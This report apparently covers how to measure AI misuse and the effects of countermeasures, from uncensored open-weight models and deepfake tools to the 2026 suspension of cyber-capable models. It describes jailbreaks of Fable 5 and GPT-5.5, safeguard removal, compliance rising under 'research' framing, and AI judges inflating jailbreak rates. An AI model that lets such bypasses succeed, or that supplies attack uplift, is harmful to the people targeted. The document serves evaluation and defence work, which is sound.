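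Some newer open-weight models also have few refusals to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten models cybersecurity tasks with 1,290 stages, some of which asked for a working attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a weakness. Of the three open-weight models, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five times and GLM 5.3 never. For tasks of this kind, an attacker would gain little by fine-tuning these three to be more compliant, so the tamper resistance of their refusals hardly matters.

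Filtering biological knowledge out of one model does not raise the cost of misuse if an equally capable unfiltered model is free on the same website, even if an attacker would have to spend $100,000 to restore what was filtered out. An access metric should therefore record the cheapest route to a given harmful capability across all available models. One developer's improvement would not change that figure until the alternatives became as difficult to misuse or fell well behind in capability.

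Early efforts can still be worthwhile. If open-weight developers adopted filtering one by one, the cheapest route to misuse would stay cheap for most of that time and become much more expensive only when the last capable unfiltered model became obsolete. An evaluator who looked only at current access would see no progress until then. The share of leading open-weight models that pass an agreed tampering test would be a useful interim measure, as long as nobody mistook a rise in that share for a reduction in misuse.

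### The counter-terrorism benchmark

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, published on 1 July 2026 by the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports the results of what the group called the first AI test built specifically around terrorist misuse. The test covered almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, including two open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across all 27, models fully refused 57 per cent of requests, and for another 15 per cent they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

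Removing safeguards makes a model much more willing to help. Evaluators also need to check the quality of its answers, because a small model may agree to everything and get the details wrong. Tech Against Terrorism warns that a refusal rate is not a safety rating and that the severity of the help matters more. It judged that around a third of all responses gave usable uplift beyond what a web search would easily find. This is a closer measure of harm than a compliance rate, but it is based only on the text and doesn't show what a person could do with it.

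The safeguards on ordinary models were also uneven. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the testers described the same request as research. Models refused roughly 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms, edged weapons and improvised chemical weapons. An overall refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, and a developer could raise its rate by concentrating on the subjects testers ask about most.

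Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative floor, because the testers asked each question once, in English, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse they had identified. That estimate is less certain for models without safeguards, since the two tested cannot represent the thousands in circulation. Testing a larger sample, with each altered model compared to its original, would show how much difference removing safeguards makes and whether it reduces accuracy.

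### Counting models with safeguards removed

Most of these altered models are on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models there whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies in compressed formats that are easier to run. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025), found 11,598 "uncensored" models on the same site.

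The totals differ mainly because the definitions differ. Lin and colleagues included any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. Their most downloaded example, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer released without moderation. Businesses and researchers build on such models for many purposes. 10a Labs counted models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed and listed copies separately, which is a better basis for judging a campaign against malicious fine-tuning. A campaigner who switched from the broad definition to the narrow one could report a fall of 70 per cent even if no models had been deleted.

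Both studies relied on automated sorting. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 of the models they identified and confirmed that all were uncensored, so false positives are probably rare under their definition. 10a Labs used a language model to classify its candidates and did not check the results against human judgement. Neither count includes private copies.

According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original models with safeguards removed each month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a new tool had sharply reduced the effort needed to remove safeguards from most models. That reduction in effort is direct evidence about access. The rise in the number of models is weaker evidence, because further versions of the same altered model give users little that the first did not.

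Deleting the original models does little to reduce supply, since other people have already copied them. Each has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, often under different accounts and on other websites. After 10a Labs collected its data, the profile and models of one account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face. If the site had announced 936 removals, that would have been 11 per cent of all the copies in the survey, but other versions remained in circulation.

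Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies, so action against them might do more than action against hundreds of small producers. To test this, an evaluator could draw a random sample of 100 altered models before the removals and check each week how many were still available anywhere in a form that runs on a home computer. If 95 were still available a month later, the removals would have achieved little, no matter how many were made. The evaluator would also need to check whether new accounts took over the copying.

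### What downloads say about harmful use

Download figures count file transfers, which are an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, explains that automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers from its own computers. The report still finds that downloads correlate strongly with other available usage data, so they are a reasonable guide to which models are popular.

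They are a much poorer guide to crime. Getting from downloads to harmful users takes two further quantities that nobody has measured well:

harmful users = downloads × people per download × share with harmful plans

The number of times an altered model has been downloaded is almost useless as an estimate of harm, because it is too uncertain how many people each download represents and how many of them have harmful plans. With invented figures, a model with a million downloads might have 50 harmful users if bots account for most downloads, so that there are only 0.05 people per download, and 0.1 per cent of those people have harmful plans. It would have 100,000 if copies spread further after downloading, so that there are 2 people per download, and 5 per cent have harmful plans.

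Applications built on the models give somewhat better evidence of what people want them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code, that used or recommended a model without safeguards. It classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and generating malware, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37 per cent. However, the malicious share doesn't measure how much people use the projects, since one popular tool could have more users than a hundred abandoned ones.

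The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the surge in altered models and coincided with the growth of a separate catalogue from which users can install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention that catalogue, while 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Convenience therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of models on offer. An evaluator who tracked only Hugging Face downloads would miss much of the demand, and a fall in those downloads could mean only that users had moved to the catalogue.

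Evidence from offenders is more directly related to harm, but there is much less of it. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users also taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or perpetrators of mass violence used AI for practical help. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but those links do not establish that the attacks would have failed without AI. If investigators routinely recorded which model an offender had used and whether someone had removed its safeguards, researchers could begin to compare the harm from altered models with the harm from hosted ones.

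## Removing image models and apps that make sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI without that person's consent. Evaluators can observe more of this misuse than of most other AI misuse. Public websites list many of the image models used to make deepfakes, with upload dates and download totals. Web-traffic data records visits to "nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Victims can answer surveys and contact hotlines, although many never learn that the images exist.

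### Counting models of real people

General image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux are open-weight. Users can teach them a particular face by training a small add-on file, using a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that many people who uploaded these files needed as few as 20 photographs of the person.

The three researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, searched for these models in two ways. They first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Only 2,804 people had uploaded them. One person uploaded 975, and about half uploaded just one each. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

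They then examined 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads, and identified by hand the ones meant to depict a real person. There were about 2,080, and 96 per cent of them depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 and Hugging Face 197.

The number of models meant for sexual images is harder to determine. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1 per cent had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit tags. The total also includes models that people used for parody or fan art. Download figures have the weakness described in the previous section, and a model downloaded once can be used to make any number of images.

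### After Civitai's ban

In April 2025 Civitai stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May the site banned models of real people altogether, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported.

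Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models. But the company had given uploaders short notice, and volunteers used that time to save copies. A reporter used the researchers' list of deleted models to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, as described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

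Two later studies also looked for deleted models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) surveyed eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026, including one that archives models from the others. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed links that users posted on an anonymous forum in early 2026. The three results are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different total.

| Source | Result | Share of what? |
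|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | At least 10% | Models of real people that Civitai deleted |
| Wang and colleagues | 12% (997 models) | Harmful models listed on the archive site |
| Cui and colleagues | 63% | Sexual models that forum users shared through one archive |

Only the first result measures how many deleted models survived, and it is a minimum because the reporter looked for copies on only one website. The other two measure what share of the models still available had been deleted somewhere. That share can be high even when a removal campaign has worked very well. If a site deleted 50,000 models and only 500 survived, the share on a forum that linked to those 500 and to 300 others would be 63 per cent. To measure survival, an evaluator would take a random sample from the Zurich list and search every major site for each model's digital fingerprint.

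*Monet* also shows how quickly people copied models. About half of the harmful models dated April 2025 reached the archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. New uploads of harmful models to Civitai hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. But only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study depicted real people. Most produced other kinds of sexual images or copied protected characters, so the upload figures are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people.

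Those 935 models can't be compared directly with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted to show a fall of 97 per cent, because the two studies used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues counted everything under one tag, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for keywords and kept only models whose descriptions openly advertised a harmful purpose. Many of the copies on Hugging Face had names like "Test model", so a keyword search would miss them.

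Disguised names do make models harder to find, at least for people who don't know about the index that the archivists maintain elsewhere. There is also some evidence that the ban caused inconvenience. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a forum user who complained in July 2025 that people had had to make their own models since the ban, and that models of two celebrities could not be found. Mentions of models and other tools on the forum rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai, but their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with activity before it.

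The share of image requests that succeed is a promising measure of access. In the same data, forum users made 17,702 requests for images, and only 62 received a reply that supplied one. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers analysed only text and their software missed some replies. Recording the share of successful requests before and after the ban would have given them direct evidence of whether people without technical skills found it harder to get images.

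Some of those people learn to make the images themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had already interacted with someone who taught others. Medeiros and colleagues recommend action against these teachers. That may be a good idea, but to show that the teaching caused users to start posting, we would also need to know what share of users who never began posting had interacted with a teacher.

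The archive also has a few large suppliers. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its stored files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, so Hugging Face could disrupt much of the storage by closing a fairly small number of accounts, at least until new ones replaced them.

Removing every celebrity model would still leave many victims unprotected. In 41 days of posts, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes and classified 56 per cent as showing non-celebrities. Newer tools can work from one photograph, so the user doesn't need a model of the victim. Cui and colleagues compare the 56 per cent with less than 5 per cent in earlier research and describe a shift towards private individuals. The shift may be real, but much of the difference comes from the choice of website, because the earlier research covered a marketplace that accepted only celebrities.

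### Visits to nudify websites

In August 2024 David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued the operators of a group of nudify websites. His office found that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). In June 2025 his office announced 10 closures and a settlement in which one company agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). Chiu later told Indicator that 11 sites had been closed, "at least in California" (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

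A site can block visitors from California and keep operating everywhere else. This protects victims in California only from people who live there and don't disguise their location. An evaluator should therefore try to open each site from several countries before counting it as closed.

Three traffic figures seem to allow a before-and-after comparison. The second comes from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). The third comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, as reported in 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

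| Period | Sites covered | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | Those in the San Francisco investigation | About 33 million visits |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | More than 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | More than 40 million unique visitors |

Each row of the table covers a different set of sites, so the two-thirds fall in traffic after the lawsuit and the quadrupling that followed are not evidence of a trend. The last row also counts visitors instead of visits, and one visitor may make many visits in a month.

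Indicator's comparison of its ten sites over time is more useful. Their combined traffic rose by 4 per cent in the six months to October 2025, a period that included the closures announced in June. Traffic to one site's main domain was more than twice its average for the previous December to May. The lawsuit evidently did not cause a large fall in traffic to the leading sites, although traffic might have grown faster without it. The choice of sites could also exaggerate the growth. If Indicator picked the ten because they were large in October, it would have left out any site that had shrunk or closed by then.

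### Telling a lasting fall from a new domain name

Nudify sites can return under new addresses, as DDoS-for-hire sites did after police seized them, and customers expect them to. In an October 2025 Reddit exchange that Medeiros and colleagues reproduce, one user asked what had happened to a service that had stopped working. Another replied that a different service "used to come back after being taken down", and a third posted a link to an alternative. The exchange shows both replacement and displacement.

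An evaluator can separate the two by recording traffic for the old domain, the operator and the whole market. The figures below are invented and show millions of visits a month.

| | Before closure | One month later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same operator's new domain | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| All other nudify sites | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.9 |

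After six months, traffic to the old domain has fallen by 100 per cent, traffic to all the operator's sites by 15 per cent and total traffic by 1 per cent. A prosecutor could accurately report the first figure, but it describes only one domain. The comparison requires a new search for sites every month, because a fixed list will shrink as old domains close, even if the market is growing.

Investigators can sometimes link a new domain to the operator of an old one because both use the same services. Indicator found that six of the ten sites it examined let people log in with a Google account and five used the internet company Cloudflare. If a company withdrew its login or payment service from the operator, and not just from one domain, moving to a new domain would help the operator less.

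Web traffic doesn't cover the whole market, since some services run as phone apps or as bots in messaging apps. Closing websites could push customers to these, and the drop in web traffic would then look like a success even though the customers had only switched services.

### Adverts, app stores and prices

Nudify services depend on larger companies to reach new customers. Medeiros and colleagues cite an investigation that identified more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a company in Hong Kong over adverts for its nudify apps. Indicator found that Meta ran at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudify tools after 10 September, which brought Indicator's total for the year to more than 25,000.

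Those adverts prove that the lawsuit did not end the problem, but they cannot show whether it reduced the problem, because the number a journalist finds depends partly on how long the journalist looks. Counting how many times people saw the adverts would also measure exposure better than counting the adverts themselves, since Meta could remove 10,000 adverts within minutes and miss one that reached a million people.

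A change in one service's own rules had a clearer effect on promotion. Many users advertise nudify services on Reddit because they earn free credits when someone follows their link. In October 2025 the most mentioned service gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints. Credits therefore seem to motivate much of the advertising. However, some users switched to other services, and fewer mentions do not necessarily mean fewer images.

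Price would be a useful check on campaigns that target payments. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study of nudify websites that found prices as low as $0.06 per image. If payment companies made it harder for operators to collect money, prices should rise, or customers should be left with slower, less convenient ways to pay.

### The Grok episode

At the end of 2025, large numbers of people began using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images. 444.hu reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of Grok's output and estimated that the chatbot produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. That is roughly 270,000 a day. Cui and colleagues report that an estimated 23,000 of the images were of children.

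The estimate covers the period before X announced restrictions in January. A fair comparison would need a second sample of the same kind of output, sorted with the same definition of "sexualised". The definition matters because it can include pictures of people in swimwear. If X blocked nudity and users asked for bikinis instead, a count that included swimwear might hardly change even though the worst images had become rare.

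The second sample would also have to be large. Images of children made up about 0.8 per cent of the estimated total of sexualised images, or roughly 8 in every 1,000. If a later sample of 1,000 contained only 4 of them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even then, the estimate's 11 days would be a poor baseline, because they fell during a craze. Demand would probably have declined as people lost interest, even without restrictions. Suppose Grok made 20,000 sexualised images a day in November, 270,000 at the peak and 30,000 in February. X could claim a fall of 89 per cent since the peak, even though the daily total was 50 per cent higher than in November. The November figure would be a better baseline for judging whether the restrictions had solved the underlying problem, and daily figures from around the date of each restriction would be better for judging its immediate effect.

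Forum data cover both periods only partly. Between June and November 2025, Grok accounted for about 13 per cent of the model mentions that Medeiros and colleagues recorded, so people interested in sexual deepfakes were discussing it well before the craze. Cui and colleagues collected posts between 27 January and 8 March 2026, after X had announced restrictions. They still found links to general-purpose services, including Grok, and a few cases of users getting around such services' safeguards. But the two teams studied different sections of the forum, and neither measured how many images Grok was producing.

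### Surveys and hotline reports

Surveys come closest to measuring harm, provided that they ask whether respondents have been victims themselves. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and another in which 13 per cent of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure is the share of teenagers who are victims. All 1,000 students at a school could have heard about the same case, and "experienced" can include seeing an image of someone else. A survey for evaluating a campaign should ask whether anyone made a sexual deepfake of the respondent in the past 12 months, and repeat the question in the same words every year.

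Counts of known cases are much lower than survey estimates. Medeiros and colleagues mention incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. One case accounted for more than 60 alleged victims, so a single investigation can noticeably change the total.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the American hotline, received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate child sexual abuse material with AI. Companies can report only the attempts they notice, so a developer that installs a better filter may block more images and send more reports in the same month. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, takes reports from the public and also searches for material itself, so its totals depend partly on how much its analysts search.

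Reports from victims can also rise when a campaign works. In simplified form:

reports = victims × share who find out × share of those who report

Suppose a country has 10,000 victims a year, of whom 20 per cent find out and a quarter of those report it to a hotline, which gives 500 reports. A campaign then reduces the number of victims to 7,000. It also publicises the problem, so 30 per cent find out and half of those report it. The hotline now receives 1,050 reports, more than twice as many as before, although there are 30 per cent fewer victims.

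The share of victims who find out may be very low to begin with. Cui and colleagues observed that images of people who were not celebrities rarely left the forum thread where they first appeared. A hotline could distinguish better reporting from more abuse by recording when each image was made. A rise in reports that consists mostly of old images suggests that more victims are coming forward, whereas a rise in reports of new images may mean more abuse. A repeated anonymous survey is another check because it doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report.

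The US Take It Down Act, passed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which gives victims a stronger reason to report them. Reports to platforms should therefore have risen after that date even if the number of deepfakes stayed the same.

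Removal times measure how well the law works for victims who complain, but platforms could present them flatteringly. A platform that received 1,000 valid requests, met 700 of them within 48 hours, with a median of 10 hours, and left 300 unanswered could advertise only the 10 hours. The share of all valid requests met within 48 hours, here 70 per cent, is less misleading. It should appear beside the share of removed images that reappeared within a month.

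The law may also move activity out of sight. Medeiros and colleagues found forum users who shared images in private groups on an encrypted messaging app because they believed the law did not cover them there. Public posts could therefore fall partly because users are hiding their activity, and not only because the law deterred them. Other users were unconcerned, and one pointed out that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day.

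### A baseline for the EU ban

On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. Nobody may sell, supply or use one in the EU, and companies that do face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It extends to general image generators that repeatedly produce such images without much modification and lack adequate safeguards, according to Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* (2026).

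An evaluation could start with the 181 sites with more than 40 million monthly visitors. The data end in March 2026, the month the European Parliament adopted its position in favour of a ban, so few operators are likely to have changed their behaviour in anticipation. But the period includes the Grok craze, which may have made people curious about nudify sites or given them a free alternative. Figures for autumn 2026 would show whether the winter was unusual.

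An evaluator would need to split the traffic by country. Because the ban began on the same day throughout the EU, the comparison would have to be with countries outside it. If visits from France and Poland fell by half while visits from Canada and Australia stayed level, the ban would be a likely cause. Some Europeans would disguise their location and be counted elsewhere, so the evaluator would also need the worldwide total. The list of sites also needs regular updating, and comparing two independently compiled lists can help estimate how many sites both missed.

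On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudify apps. Their answers will be much more useful if they include numbers for the months before December, such as installations of apps they later removed and views of adverts in each country. A description of new review procedures would show what the companies did, but not whether it reduced the spread of the apps.

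General image generators need a different baseline, because nearly all their traffic is legitimate. Authorised testers could send each one the same set of requests every month, using photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, and record how often it produced a banned image. Testers who had not started before December could still test older versions of the open-weight models, but nobody can now test a hosted service as it was in November.

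Complaints will be hard to interpret in the first year because the Commission has opened a new complaint tool for systems that its AI Office supervises. Complaints made through the tool will start from zero and rise whether or not the ban works. A survey of victims is therefore especially valuable. It is also urgent, because a survey early in 2027 that asks about the previous 12 months would still mostly cover the period before the ban.

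## Withholding and suspending cyber-capable models in 2026

Campaigns against deepfake tools usually start after the tools have spread. The developer of a hosted model can act earlier by choosing who gets access. In 2026, a developer and then a government tried to control access to models that were unusually good at hacking.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the program's maker) in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan a general release. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the claim. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding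 in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, note that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model before.

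The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

### What each side treated as evidence

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company later learned more about what led to the order. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

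*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that officials had heard of jailbreaks by several other companies. The officials described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem. The government's public evidence of danger was therefore that a bypass existed and that a source it trusted had reported it.

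Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new and exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It gave other models the same tasks and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The comparison is useful because it estimates uplift. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the retests covered only the flaws in the report, so they could not rule out that the bypass would work on harder tasks.

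As evidence of safety, Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of harmful help. Testing hours measure activity, and their value depends on who does the testing. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. AISI also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

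Before the controls ended, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the safeguards as they were before and after this change. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the test supports the company's view that the risk was low even before the fix.

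Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He did not say what level of risk had justified the ban or what lower level had justified lifting it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the danger fell during those 19 days or officials changed their estimate of it.

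### Time bought as the outcome

The main benefit of such restrictions is the time they buy. To credit that time to a particular restriction, an evaluator has to compare two dates:

time bought by the restriction = date the targeted people get the capability with the restriction − date they would have got it without the restriction

Anthropic's retests imply that the June suspension did not delay attackers' access to the kind of flaw-finding described in the Amazon report, because other models could already do that work. The suspension itself delayed access to the full abilities of Mythos 5 by at most 19 days, and only if someone would otherwise have stolen access or defeated Fable 5's safeguards in that time. The new filter may have caused a longer delay because it stayed in place afterwards.

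A rival soon caught up with Mythos Preview, which limited how long withholding it could have an effect. On 30 April AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview, but that difference means little with so few attempts. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

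OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and had its own safeguards, so the model's release did not give every criminal the capability. The delay gained by withholding a model ends more clearly when an open-weight model with similar capability is released. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

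| Route to a capability like that of Mythos Preview | When | Delay after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's hosted model, behind safeguards | By 30 April | 23 days at most |
| An open-weight model, if the July estimate holds | Early August to early November | 4 to 7 months |

The second row is a projection. Mythos Preview may have been a bigger advance than the models AISI used to estimate the lag, in which case open-weight developers would need longer to match it.

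A later joint test by AISI and CAISI somewhat supports a longer lag on the hardest tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kimi K3 outperformed all previous open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards did not block those tasks. If those American models were newer than Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 could be far behind them and still close to Mythos Preview. A gap in scores does not convert directly into months, so the July range is still more useful for planning.

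Even if the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is accurate, it is only an upper limit on the delay that withholding achieved. Anthropic could have released a heavily guarded model in April, as it did with Fable 5 in June. The safeguards might have stopped most would-be attackers, in which case withholding the model delayed only those who could have bypassed them. Attributing the full 4 to 7 months to withholding assumes that all attackers would otherwise have had unrestricted use from the first day.

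### Why controls weaken without a change of policy

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses an economic model to explain why such delays tend to run out. The model assumes that each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After one developer has demonstrated the capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge reduce that cost, so more actors find it worth paying. The authorities tolerate access by some of them and have to restrain the rest, which may eventually take more work than they can sustain.

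In this invented example, the cost starts at $100 million and halves every six months, and each halving doubles the number of actors willing to pay. The authorities tolerate five of them and spend $2 million a year restraining each of the others.

| | Cost of the capability | Actors willing to pay | Actors to restrain | Annual enforcement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 million | 5 | 0 | $0 |
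| After 1 year | $25 million | 20 | 15 | $30 million |
| After 2 years | $6.25 million | 80 | 75 | $150 million |

If the authorities can spend $100 million a year, they run out of money after about 21 months, although nobody has relaxed a rule. A control that doubled the cost of the capability would delay this by six months, which is the time the cost takes to halve again. With a steady decline in cost, the general formula is:

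time bought = halving time × log₂(factor by which the control raises the cost)

Quadrupling the cost would gain 12 months if the cost halves every six months, but only six months if it halves every three. The money would also last longer, about 26 months, if restraining each actor cost $1 million instead of $2 million.

Sytsma concludes that a control regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the invented example, the conditions are that the cost of the capability keeps falling, enough actors want it at the lower price, and enforcement costs outgrow the budget. This list comes from the example, not from Sytsma. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. The time gained should go into defences, especially control of the other inputs an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm.

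Of the measures that follow from the model, the most useful for a campaign to track is probably the lowest price of a given hacking capability, whether it comes from a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight model. An evaluator could price each route every month and run the same test on what it provides to check its quality, as a purity test does for cocaine.

Campaigners also need to estimate how many groups want the capability and can afford it, what it costs to restrain each one, and how many they fail to reach. The first estimate will be rough, because criminals and intelligence services don't publish their budgets. Whether the number is rising or falling still matters, because a campaign that blocks 20 groups a year falls behind if 60 new ones can afford the capability each year.

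### Why jailbreak rates mislead

The June dispute began with a jailbreak, and developers and researchers often summarise a model's safety as the share of attempted jailbreaks that succeed. Riegler and colleagues tested how well this rate tracks harm. They made 225 automated attempts on each of two models, requesting help with explosives, phishing and hacking. Another AI model judged whether each answer complied. One of the researchers then read every answer that the judge had counted as a success and checked whether it contained specific, usable means of causing harm. They call the resulting figure the Effective Harm Rate:

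Effective Harm Rate = attempts that produced verified, usable harmful content ÷ all attempts

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the AI judge counted as successful | 90 (40.0%) | 137 (60.9%) |
| Attempts verified as harmful | 0 (0%) | 103 (45.8%) |

GPT-4o judged Claude's answers and often counted refusals as successful jailbreaks because they followed the requested format. Claude judged GPT-4o's answers, so the two models' raw jailbreak rates came from different judges and are not comparable. A buyer who rejected any model with a rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both and missed a very large difference between them.

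The gap between GPT-4o and Claude is more certain than the exact figures. One person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can check how far a second reader would have agreed. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide also rated GPT-4o as more harmful, but they rated between 1.9 and 11.6 per cent of Claude's answers as harmful, partly because the guide gives credit for partial help. Newer models had replaced both models by mid-2026, and the results do not cover Fable 5 or its contemporaries.

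*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in the wider literature. Of the 76 papers it reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. It also applied eight common automated judges to the same answers from two models. For one type of attack, one judge rated the first model more vulnerable, at 4.4 per cent against 1.9, and another rated the second more vulnerable, at 7.7 per cent against 3.5. A human reader found little difference between the models. The first gap may have been due to chance, but a developer could still make its model look better by choosing a favourable judge.

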